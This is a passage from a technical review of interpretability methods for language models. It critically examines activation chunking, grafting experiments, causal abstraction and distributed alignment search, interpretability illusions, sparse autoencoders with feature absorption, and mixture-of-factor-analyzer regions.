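The other main test used 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear boundaries between events. In the predictable part, two tokens from the same event were much more similar on average than two tokens from different events. Similarity between tokens was generally low in the new part and in the standard sparse autoencoders. Lubana and colleagues subtracted the mean first, so a vector common to all positions can't explain the result.

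Distance within the text might explain why tokens from the same event have more similar codes. In a story with three events of 30 tokens each, two tokens from the same event are about 10 tokens apart on average, while two from different events are about 40 apart. Any code that changes slowly through the text would therefore be more similar within events, and an average over earlier positions is likely to change slowly. Clustering such a code would also tend to produce continuous stretches of text. A fairer test would compare pairs of tokens the same distance apart, some within an event and others on either side of an event boundary.

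The method resembles a theory of how people divide experience into events, which Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007. According to the theory, people maintain a mental model of what is happening and use it to predict what comes next. When their predictions suddenly get worse, they update the model and perceive a new event. The predictable part of an activation roughly corresponds to the mental model, and the new part to the prediction errors.

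In a typical psychological experiment, however, viewers mark the boundaries themselves, by pressing a button whenever they think one event in a film has ended. In the story experiment, GPT-5 put the boundaries into the text and the researchers' analysis recovered them. Elman's letter-by-letter network is closer to the human viewers, because its own prediction errors rose at the start of each word. Researchers could check whether Gemma's prediction errors rise more at event boundaries than at other sentence breaks. Without such a test, the story experiment shows that researchers can recover the events, but not that Gemma itself treats them as units.

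*Right Reset* (Vegeto, 2026) relies more on the model's own behaviour. For each possible boundary, the method deletes all the text before it, runs the model again on the next 24 tokens, and compares the new hidden states with the original ones. If they barely change, the text after the boundary depends little on what came before. Vegeto tested the method on 60 passages, each made by joining three to six records on similar topics without separators. It recovered 47.7% of the records almost intact, compared with 25.9% for a conventional method based on changes in meaning. The best score computed from the same layer without deleting text recovered 19%. On ordinary Wikipedia articles, where sentences and topics provide clues, the method did no better than the conventional one.

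The elements of a psychological chunk have strong links to each other and weak links to anything outside it. The deletion test checks only for the weak outside links. The records also came from separate documents, so a good language model should treat them as fairly independent even if it never represents any of them as a whole. To show that a model represents whole records, researchers would need to find an internal state that stands for an entire record or event, insert it while the model processes another text, and see whether the model continues as if that event had happened there.

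## Whether the units match causal mechanisms

To test whether a network uses its activation chunks, Wu and colleagues overwrote hidden states and watched the output. The reasoning behind such experiments is that if a chunk is present when a concept is present, and writing the chunk into the network changes the output as the concept would, then the chunk must be the mechanism by which the network handles the concept.

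The claim about presence holds fairly well for words like "cheese", but it gives the conclusion little support. Earlier work found that activations can correlate strongly with a concept and still have almost no effect on predictions in tasks that use the concept. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, by Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who are not the chunking researchers, cites this work. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the interventions.

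### Grafts in small recurrent networks

Grafting means overwriting a hidden state, or some of its neurons, with the values of an activation chunk. Wu and colleagues started with a small recurrent network that had received E and then A, and so predicted B. When they replaced its hidden state with the one for A, B or C and fed in B, C or D, the network predicted C, D or E, respectively. They call the shift reliable, but they illustrate it with these cases rather than counting how often it occurs.

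Because the letter changed along with the state, it is hard to tell which of them moved the prediction. If $U$ and $V$ are the output layer's weights for the current letter and the new hidden state, the scores for the next letter are

$$o_n = U x_n + V h_n + c = (U + V W_x)\,x_n + V W_h\,h_{n-1} + \text{constant}$$

The current letter and the previous state contribute separately to the network's prediction. If ABCD is the only word, C always follows B, so the letter B may be enough to produce C whatever the state. A better test would use the overlapping words ABCD and CDAB. One could keep the current letter as D and graft in either the state that follows ABC or the state that follows a C at the start of a word. The network should predict E with the first state and A with the second.

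Even that graft would have to work if the copied state were exact. The network's whole behaviour follows from two rules,

$$h_n = f(h_{n-1}, x_n), \qquad o_n = g(h_n, x_n)$$

and it has no other memory. Two copies with the same hidden state that go on to read the same letters will give the same outputs from then on, much as a video game continues identically from the same saved file if the player presses the same buttons. Copying in the state that follows ABC must therefore produce the predictions that follow ABC. This would also be true of a network with random weights, or of one whose state mixed together a dozen quantities that nobody could name.

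Wu and colleagues grafted averages rather than exact copies, and they found that an average is close enough to the true state. When the network is confident, the graft can be somewhat wrong without changing the top prediction. If the network gives the right letter a probability of 95% and the runner-up 5%, their scores differ by ln 19, or about 2.9, so the graft would have to shift that difference by more than 2.9 to change the top prediction. The result supports averages as a compact description of the states, but it doesn't isolate a mechanism.

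Another experiment tested whether grafting could help a network reuse what it had learned. The researchers trained two identical networks on the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN among Es, then trained both further on ABCDLMN. The only unfamiliar step in the new word is from D to L, because the networks had learned to predict E after D. In one network, whenever D appeared, the researchers grafted in the average state from the point in JKLMN where K follows J, after which the network predicts L. That network predicted the new sequence more accurately than the other, whose performance dropped as usual.

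These results are quantitative learning curves. The fuller paper adds a comparison that Wu and colleagues did not have in their first one. Replacing only the hidden state helped, but replacing only the input letter did not, so the benefit came from the state.

However, the researchers picked the state that supplies the one missing prediction and inserted it when that prediction was due. They could test whether the network had learned the new word by stopping the grafts and checking if it still predicted L after D. They could also compare the graft with the smallest change to the hidden state that makes L the top prediction. If this change helped just as much, the improvement would come from supplying the answer rather than from reusing part of JKLMN.

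### Grafting and freezing in LLaMA-3-8B

Grafting may fail in a large transformer because population averaging (PA) selects only some of the 4,096 coordinates, and the model can still attend to the unaltered states at other positions. Wu and colleagues tested grafting in LLaMA-3-8B by overwriting the selected coordinates at one token of a prompt with the averages for "cheese", "cake" or "cheesecake". The model's continuation drifted towards the grafted topic. They also tried freezing, which sets the chunk's neurons to zero, on prompts designed to elicit a particular word. Freezing could prevent the model from using that word.

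Both results are demonstrations. Wu and colleagues report no success rate or comparison with other neurons for either, so it is unclear how often the interventions work.

The simplest explanation for the graft's effect is that it inserts a word into the prompt. At layer 0, a word that is always the same token always has the same vector, so PA keeps every coordinate and grafting the chunk is identical to typing the word. In the next few layers, grafting may still have much the same effect as typing the word. A prompt that mentions cheese would be expected to produce text about cheese. An obvious baseline is to put the actual word at that position and compare the continuations, which would parallel the input comparison in the small networks.

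### Zero and random neurons

Freezing has a different problem, because zero is not a neutral value. In the earlier example with four neurons, neuron 1 averaged 2.0 for "cheese" and was 0.5 for "cake", while neuron 4 was 0.5 for both. Setting neuron 1 to zero pushes it past its value for "cake" rather than removing information about the word. Setting neuron 4 to zero changes something the two words share, which may disturb predictions unrelated to cheese. PA is especially prone to this because it favours steady neurons, including those that are steady for every word. Replacing each value with its average over ordinary text would leave neuron 4 unchanged.

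A model may also fail to write "cheese" because freezing neurons has damaged it generally. Suppose a model gives "cheese" a probability of 60% after a prompt, and freezing a chunk of 1,000 neurons reduces it to 5%. If freezing 1,000 random neurons has the same effect, the experiment shows only that freezing that many neurons damages the model.

The random sets should match the chunk in both the number of neurons and the total size of the change, because some coordinates may be far larger than others. With 19 such sets, a chunk with no special role would have the largest effect of the 20 only one time in 20. Recording the effects on "butter" and on the model's predictions for unrelated text would also help. A good result would show that the chunk matters for "cheese" in particular, but not what the chunk represents.

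### Changing one variable at a time

Suppose a network's hidden state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 if the last letter was A and −1 if it was C, and the second is 1 inside a word and 0 outside. Inside a word, B follows A and D follows C. Outside a word, E comes next. An analyst averages the states for A inside words to get the chunk (1, 1), then grafts it into a network whose state is (−1, 0). The prediction changes from E to B, so the analyst concludes that the chunk is how the network represents the letter A.

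A stricter test would take just one of the two quantities from the other state:

| What should change | Correct state | Correct prediction | Prediction after the graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letter only | (1, 0) | E | B |
| Word in progress only | (−1, 1) | D | B |
| Both | (1, 1) | B | B |

A causal variable is a quantity that the network computes and then uses, so that changing it alone changes the output predictably. The graft controls the output, but it captures the values of two causal variables together, so it gives the right answer only when both should change.

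Causal abstraction generalizes this kind of test. The analyst writes a simple algorithm that might describe the network and matches each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the network's activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because the analyst chooses the algorithm before searching for its variables in the network.

The test is an interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The analyst works out what the algorithm would output for the base if one of its variables took the value it has for the source. The analyst then copies the matching activations from the network's run on the source into its run on the base. Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's. At 100%, the algorithm is a faithful account of the network under the interventions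 tried.

In the table's example, copying one neuron changes one variable. That stops working if the network instead stores the sum and the difference of the two numbers. The base state (−1, 0) becomes (−1, −1), and the source state (1, 1) becomes (2, 0). Copying only the first neuron gives (2, −1), which corresponds to a letter of 0.5 and a word-in-progress value of 1.5. Neither value ever occurs. No choice of neurons changes the letter alone, but a change along the right direction does:

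$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + \left(v^{\top}h_{\text{source}} - v^{\top}h_{\text{base}}\right)v$$

With $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the formula adds (2, 2) to the base and gives (1, 1), which means a letter of 1 and a word-in-progress value of 0. PA can only choose neurons, so it would miss the variable here.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions by adjusting $v$ with gradient descent until the swap makes the network produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues recount that DAS showed that a simple network for comparing pairs of objects carried out an intuitive symbolic computation exactly, but only in representations spread over many neurons.

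They also used it on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with sentences like the earlier one about Alice and Bob, where the model must supply the name that appears only once. Their proposed algorithm first determines whether the repeated name came first, then outputs the other name. For this variable, a single direction in the residual stream reached about 70% accuracy after layer 8, compared with about 11% before that layer.

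Most of the increase came from the attention block, yet no single attention head in it scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together scored below 20%. This is good evidence for looking at many units jointly, because the variable is hard to see in any one component. The evidence comes from the variable's effect on the answer, not just from a recurring pattern.

### Dormant pathways

A successful swap can still mislead if it changes the output by a route the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show how in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, using a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units are $(x, 0, x)$. The output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1, which equals $x$. The first unit is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero in normal use. The third carries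 $x$ to the output.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which doesn't involve the third unit, adds (2, 2, 0) to the base and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The two inputs produce different values in the disconnected first unit, and the swap uses that difference to activate the dormant second unit.

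Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small on the task with the two names. They used DAS to find one direction in the hidden activations of the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream after that layer. They then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on the relevant later components. The middle column below gives the average percentage by which each swap reduced the gap between the logits (the model's raw scores) of the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the model tends to give the wrong name the higher logit, which is the aim of the swap.

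| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in the gap | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the MLP's hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

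In the residual stream, the swap passes both checks. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and swapping all of the MLP's activations has no useful effect. DAS found a direction with a stronger effect even after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

The same problem can affect attempts to locate facts. ROME edits a fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer, so that a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", for example. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues approximated such edits with changes along one direction. When they removed the disconnected part, almost none of the effect remained. An edit can therefore succeed without showing where the model stores the fact.

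Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as discoveries about distributed representations. They consider a flip rate of 4% a failure to find anything. They also note that the gap between two logits can halve without changing the answer, as when a name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half is large for one component, because three such components together would change the answer.

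The reply makes a stronger objection to the experiments on facts, where Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction trained this way only has to make the model return the source's answer, and many directions could do that.

The two sides also disagree about the three-unit network. Wu, Geiger and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, swap along what is left, and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5, which would mean the check rejects the unit that carries the signal. But the swap formula requires a vector of length one, and they don't rescale the shortened vector. Rescaling it gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction passes too, because only one direction in this hidden layer affects the output and both remainders lie along it. The check therefore can't distinguish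 the two in this network, which supports the reply's general point but not its calculation. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in this example, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the directions.

The disagreement later narrowed. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, became a co-author of the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) say the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. They also consider swaps in the residual stream safer, because everything a model computes at a position has to pass through it.

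This is some reassurance for chunking, since the LLaMA grafts are in the residual stream. But PA overwrites some coordinates and leaves the rest, which can create combinations the model never produces. Suppose two coordinates are both 2 for "cheese" and both 0 for other words, and a later neuron responds to the first minus the second, so it is normally inactive. If PA keeps only the first coordinate, grafting "cheese" onto another word gives (2, 0), and the neuron activates. The text might then change because of a neuron that is inactive when the model reads "cheese".

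### How flexible the match can be

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, compares methods on shared tasks and models. One part tests how well methods find the components and connections that a model needs for a task. The best methods in this part either estimated each component's effect on the output or learned which components to keep. The other part tests how well methods find a given causal variable within a hidden state. DAS did best, while sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

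DAS's win is unsurprising, because the method uses labelled examples and optimises for the effect of the swap. The result for sparse autoencoders matters more here, because it shows that a dictionary of readable features doesn't necessarily bring an analyst any closer to the variables a model uses. Wu and colleagues report no MIB score for PA, but Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Directions to Regions* that units based on regions can often compete with DAS at locating variables.

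Interchange interventions also have a weakness, because their results depend on the kind of map the analyst may use to match activations to variables. DAS uses linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, arbitrarily powerful maps can match any network to any algorithm.

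A small example shows how this can happen. A network reads two binary digits, $a$ and $b$, stores them as the number $h = 2a + b$, and outputs 1 if $h$ is at least 2. It simply reports $a$. An analyst proposes a more roundabout algorithm, which first computes whether the digits differ, calls the result $d$, and then outputs 1 if $d$ and $b$ differ. This also gives $a$. The analyst matches the four hidden states to the variables as follows:

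| Hidden state $h$ | $d$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the base is state 0 and the source is state 1. Taking $d$ from the source and keeping $b$ from the base gives $d = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is state 2. The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so the accuracy is 100%, even though the digits are compared in the table, never in the network. A linear map couldn't replace the table, because $d$ goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as $h$ increases.

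Allowing only linear maps would avoid the problem, but this assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Without that assumption, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance complexity against accuracy. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that interchange intervention accuracy also assumes that different variables occupy separate activations, which may not be true of real networks.

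A state belongs to an activation chunk if it falls within a region, so activation chunks aren't linear. The four rows of the table could be four chunks, and an analyst who is allowed as many chunks as there are states can match a network to almost anything. PA gives the analyst much less freedom, because the only choice is among 40 tolerances and PA doesn't use the outputs that a swap produces. The objection is much weaker if the analyst fixes the chunks before running any swaps.

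### A test with cakes and books

To show that a chunk is a causal variable, an experiment needs a state that carries at least two variables, so that one can change while the other stays the same. Nouns provide a convenient case. The word "cakes" tells a model both what the item is and that there is more than one. After "The cakes on the table", the model should prefer "are" to "is". After "The cakes on the table had just been", it should prefer "baked" to "printed". For "book", both preferences should be reversed. Swapping at the noun then has four possible results:

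| State at the noun | "is" or "are" | "baked" or "printed" |
|---|---|---|
| "cakes", unchanged | are | baked |
| "cakes" with the item from "book" | are | printed |
| "cakes" with the number from "book" | is | baked |
| The whole state from "book" | is | printed |

The researchers would first confirm that the model gets ordinary sentences right. They would then run PA on separate text, labelling "book" and "books" as one concept and "cake" and "cakes" as another, and keep the resulting neurons and averages fixed. Next, they would graft the book chunk onto "cakes" in new sentences and count how often the model chooses both "are" and "printed". Doing nothing or copying the whole state would score 0%, and guessing would score 25%. With 400 sentence pairs covering many nouns, the margin of error would be at most about five percentage points.

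The controls would use the same sentences. Swapping random sets of neurons, matched for number and size of change, would show whether the chosen neurons matter. DAS, trained on other sentences, would show how well a swap at that layer can work. In a freezing test, the researchers would replace the activations of the chunk's neurons with their averages over many nouns. The model should then lose its preference for "baked" but still choose "are".

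This design can also check for dormant pathways, because "The books on the table" is an ordinary phrase with the right item and the right number. If the graft works by the model's usual route, activity in later layers should resemble the activity for that phrase. If the answers are right but the later activity is unlike anything the model normally produces, the graft probably works by another route.

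PA might do well on this test if grammatical number has its own coordinates. A strict tolerance would exclude a coordinate that is 1 for plurals and −1 for singulars, so the graft wouldn't touch it. But if a thousand coordinates each differ by only 0.05 between singular and plural, they could all pass the tolerance. The graft would then overwrite them with values halfway between the singular and plural values, and the model would have little basis for choosing between "is" and "are".

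## Regions or directions: chunking compared with sparse dictionary learning

A hidden state usually carries several pieces of information at once, as the state at "cakes" carries both an item and a number. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the state as a sum of directions, each with its own coefficient. An activation chunk is a region that a state is either inside or outside. How the concepts combine determines which description is more compact.

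### Ten concepts, 1,024 combinations

Suppose a layer represents ten independent yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the text is in French and whether it is about food. If each concept adds its own direction when it is present, the hidden state is

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i f_i$$

where each $c_i$ is 0 or 1. Ten directions are enough to describe every state. But there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states, so a method that gives each state a single label needs up to 1,024 regions to keep them all apart. Unsupervised chunk discovery (UCD) is such a method. The 2,000 vectors that Wu and colleagues trained for each layer could cover every combination of ten concepts, but not of eleven.

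The count is lower if few concepts are present at a time. With at most two of the ten present, there are only 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 combinations. But the count still grows with the number of concepts, and under the same limit 1,000 concepts have about 500,000 combinations.

Population averaging (PA) avoids the problem in principle because its regions can overlap. A state can belong to both the "French" chunk and the "food" chunk, so ten chunks might be enough. In practice, the other concepts present in a state move it away from the average for a given concept, which widens that concept's region. Suppose the ten directions have length one, are at right angles to one another, and are spread over so many neurons that leaving some out doesn't help. If each concept is present 10% of the time, the average state for the first concept is $f_1 + 0.1(f_2 + \dots + f_{10})$. When the first concept occurs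 with two others, the squared distance from this average is 2 × 0.9² + 7 × 0.1² = 1.69. A state with none of the ten concepts is closer, at 1² + 9 × 0.1² = 1.09.

PA sets the radius by the farthest training occurrence, so a single occurrence with two other concepts is enough for the region to include empty states. Nearly a quarter of the occurrences would have at least two other concepts. The dot product with $f_1$ is exactly 1 when the first concept is present and 0 when it isn't, whatever else is in the text.

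### Seven days on a circle

The days of the week combine differently, because a date falls on only one of them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days as points on a circle, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circle to add days to a date. The evidence that they use it is narrower than this claim. As Shi and colleagues explain, swapping the circular part of a hidden state had most of the effect of swapping the whole layer, which shows that the circle can carry the answer but not that the model computes with it. GPT-2 small also had a clean circle but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

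Two coordinates are enough to describe a circle in a plane. An SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it can cover the plane with four features pointing right, left, up and down. For a day at angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius one, their coefficients add up to $|\cos\theta| + |\sin\theta|$, which averages about 1.27 over seven evenly spaced days. With seven features, each pointing at one day, the sum is always 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the one with a separate feature for each day.

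Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such splitting in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained five types of SAE and studied several concepts with curved representations, including days, years, colours and temperatures. For each concept, they counted how many dictionary features they needed to rebuild its curve. Adding features kept improving the fit well beyond the number of dimensions the curve occupies, so the dictionaries had spread each curve over many partly redundant features. Individual features responded to a limited stretch of the curve, much as a neuron in motor cortex responds most to movements near its preferred direction.

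Some of this division is efficient. Most of the SAEs represented years with some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade. Ten last-digit features and ten decade features can together identify 100 years, while giving each year its own region would take 100 regions.

Working out which features belong together is harder. Bhalla and colleagues found that statistics on which features are active together revealed the groups, but comparing the features' directions didn't. Features for different days are hardly ever active on the same token, which is a sign that they are related. The same method also found a group that the researchers hadn't been looking for, concerned with measurement error in scientific text.

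The curve between the days may not represent anything in the model. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state around the circle at a steady speed. When they did this at layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. The change was smoother at layer 28, close to the output, so smooth steering there doesn't show that the model has a continuous representation.

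Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that might fill the gaps. They tried time of day because *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* had found that the circles represent time as continuous. Clock times did shift the state towards a neighbouring day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "notably dusty" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Uncertainty between two days didn't fill the gaps either, since it mostly moved states towards the centre of the circle.

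This is good evidence for separate states, consistent with a chunking account, but not for fixed regions. In 32,799 excerpts of web text, states for the same day were typically scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven resulting states, the scatter fell to 0.23. The preceding text evidently adds much the same vector to all seven days, so a fixed region for "Monday" in this plane would also include many Tuesdays.

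The result also makes the splitting look less like a mistake, because seven features describe seven separate states reasonably well, although they leave out the order of the days.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one feature with several more specific ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied it using a task with clear answers, naming the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, they found one feature for words starting with a capital "L" and another for words starting with a small "l". They don't consider this a serious problem, since both features are easy to recognise and an analyst can combine them.

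But splitting doesn't have to reflect anything in the model. Shi and colleagues describe a test on artificial data consisting of two round clusters in 100 dimensions, which two regions would describe exactly. A random dictionary of 1,000 directions had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two directions over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

Absorption is more troublesome. Suppose $s$ is the direction for "starts with S" and $t$ is the direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. Other words that start with S give the state $s$, and "short" gives $s + t$. A dictionary with the features $s$ and $t$ needs both to rebuild "short", for a sparsity penalty of 2. If the second feature points along $s + t$ instead, it can rebuild "short" alone, with a coefficient of about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the states perfectly, but the second has the lower penalty,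 so training favours it.

For this to work, the first feature must not activate on "short". Most recent SAEs learn separate weights for computing the coefficients, so the first feature's coefficient can be the dot product of the state with $s - t$, which is 1 for other S words and 0 for "short". An analyst who looks at the feature's strongest examples will see only S words and conclude that it detects them all. The problem arises because one concept always occurs with another. It doesn't depend on superposition, since the two directions here don't overlap.

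Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A feature at layer 3 looked like a detector for words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word was active. The "short" feature pointed only slightly in the "starts with S" direction, but it was about five times as strong as the first feature usually is, so it contributed about as much. Removing the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for the letter S, but removing everything in it except the part along the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect.

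Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. Average rates reached about 35%, but this is hard to interpret as a general figure. The measure relies on thresholds the researchers set by inspecting examples, and it doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, after the model has moved the letter information to another token. They think it underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where a single feature takes over. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has estimated how often it gives false positives.

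Several newer designs try to prevent the problem. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty for spreading one concept over several features, and *Tree SAE* (2026) tries to learn general and specific features as a hierarchy. An earlier design, the Matryoshka SAE, trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. According to Shi and colleagues, in a large benchmark it was the only one of seven designs whose absorption didn't get worse as the dictionary grew. They add that the nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so a hierarchy in the dictionary doesn't show that the model has one.

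Unsupervised regions have the same problem because UCD assigns each state to only one vector. If "short" has its own vector, a vector for S words cannot include it. PA does better because the analyst can label "short" as an S word, but the analyst must already know which concept to look for.

### Finding concepts nobody has named

SAEs have done poorly against simple baselines when researchers already know the concept, as the earlier comparison with probes showed. A basic reason, according to Peng and colleagues, is that a classifier trained on an SAE's coefficients can't have more information than one trained on the original hidden state, and usually has less. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

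Peng and colleagues argue that these tests don't measure what SAEs are good at, which is suggesting concepts that nobody had specified. In one of their examples, researchers studying what makes people click on news headlines trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models or from prompting a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful. In another, a feature for "rabbit" was active before a language model began the second line of a rhyming couplet. This suggested that the model had chosen its rhyme in advance, and interventions supported this.

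By the same argument, absorption matters less for discovery than for monitoring. A feature that misses "short" can still give a researcher the idea of looking for words that start with S. The researcher can then label the data directly and no longer needs the feature. But a monitor that has to catch every instance of deception still depends on its feature.

This defence is convincing for studying text, where a researcher can check a hypothesis about headlines without looking inside the model. It is less complete for studying the model itself, because labelling the text doesn't show that the model uses the concept. A plausible description also offers little reassurance, since Shi and colleagues report that SAEs with parts frozen at random values, or kept close to them, scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

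The defence also doesn't favour directions over regions, because UCD and other clustering methods produce unlabelled candidates too, and researchers could describe and test them in the same way. The SAE method in the headline study outperformed topic models, an older way of grouping texts, but this doesn't show how SAEs would compare with clusters of hidden states.

### A centre and a few local directions

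Shafran and colleagues combine regions and directions with an older statistical model, the mixture of factor analyzers. It describes a hidden state $x$ in region $k$ as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region. The columns of $W_k$ are a few directions in which states in that region tend to vary, and the numbers in $z$ give the position along each direction. $\varepsilon$ is noise that varies independently in each coordinate. Training adjusts the centres, the directions and the frequency of each region to make the recorded states as probable as possible. For a new state, the model computes how probable each region is.

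Because each region has its own shape, the nearest centre isn't always the right one. Suppose region A is centred at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 horizontally and 0.1 vertically, while region B is centred at (3, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both directions. The state (3, 0) is closer to B's centre, but it is one standard deviation from A's centre and ten from B's. The mixture therefore assigns it to A, while a method that uses only the nearest centre would wrongly assign it to B. Dalvi and colleagues had a similar difficulty with the irregular clusters in BERT.

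Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million hidden states from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each region had ten local directions. Some regions covered a broad theme, such as films, and others a single word. Moving a state towards the centre of a region for "National" made continuations like "Museum" and "Association" more likely. One of that region's local directions favoured "League" and "Hockey", and another favoured "Congress" and "Committee".

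Regions split concepts too. In the mixtures with 8,000 regions, 61% of the sampled regions shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions in a neighbourhood about emotions. An analyst still has to work out which regions belong together, but closeness between their centres seems to be a more useful guide than closeness between SAE directions was for Bhalla and colleagues.

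Leaving out the local directions and describing each state only by its nearest k-means centre made the squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large. The comparison with published SAEs was mixed. According to the paper's text, SAEs always had the lower error, but its figures show that the largest mixture had the lower error in two of the four layers.

### Where the causal variables are

The researchers then tested whether the parts of a mixture match causal variables, using two tasks from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. RAVEL tests whether an intervention can change one attribute of an entity, such as the continent a city is in. The multiple-choice task concerns the position of the correct answer. For both tasks, the researchers used labelled examples to learn which parts of the decomposition to swap. The benchmark uses the same procedure for SAEs, while distributed alignment search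 (DAS) learns its own directions. The scores are percentages.

| Model and variable | SAE | Mixture | Mixture, centres only | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 86 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 64 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 59 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 64.9 | 80.2 | 39 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | not tested | 81.1 |
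| Llama-3.1-8B, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | not tested | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | not tested | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 65.6 | 70.5 | not tested | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the SAEs on every task and came close to DAS on most of RAVEL. However, these particular mixtures had the advantage of being trained on the benchmark's own training examples, while the SAEs had learned their dictionaries from general text. The mixtures had only 25 to 250 regions, and their reported scores are the best of several settings.

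The centres-only column matters most for chunking, because a centre is much like the average PA computes or the vector UCD learns. Replacing one centre with another can change a variable that differs between regions, and for RAVEL this worked as well as using the whole mixture. It can't change a variable that differs only within a region, since all the states there have the same centre. In the multiple-choice task, using centres alone lowered the score from 80% to 39%. If the state just before an answer lies in much the same region whichever option is correct, the position of that option must be encoded in the part of the state that an average leaves out. Grafting the average would then transfer the general situation but not the answer.

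A good RAVEL score is weak evidence for any particular kind of unit. Shafran and colleagues found that a single factor analyzer, which has one centre for all states and therefore no separate regions, matched the mixture on RAVEL. The partly random SAEs that Shi and colleagues describe also did as well as fully trained ones on a version of RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72).

The experiment shows that centres alone can miss a variable the model uses, but it doesn't show that finding the variable requires regions. On multiple choice, the single factor analyzer scored only about 35%, which the researchers take as support for local regions, but it may have failed because it had too few directions. DAS scored 92% with directions that are the same everywhere. Principal components, the global directions of greatest variation, reached 77.9% on Gemma and 74.3% on Llama, where they beat the mixture.

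### Steering towards a place

Steering tests the units in another way. Instead of adding a multiple of a direction, as is usual with SAEs, Shafran and colleagues moved the state part of the way to a centre:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\mu_k$$

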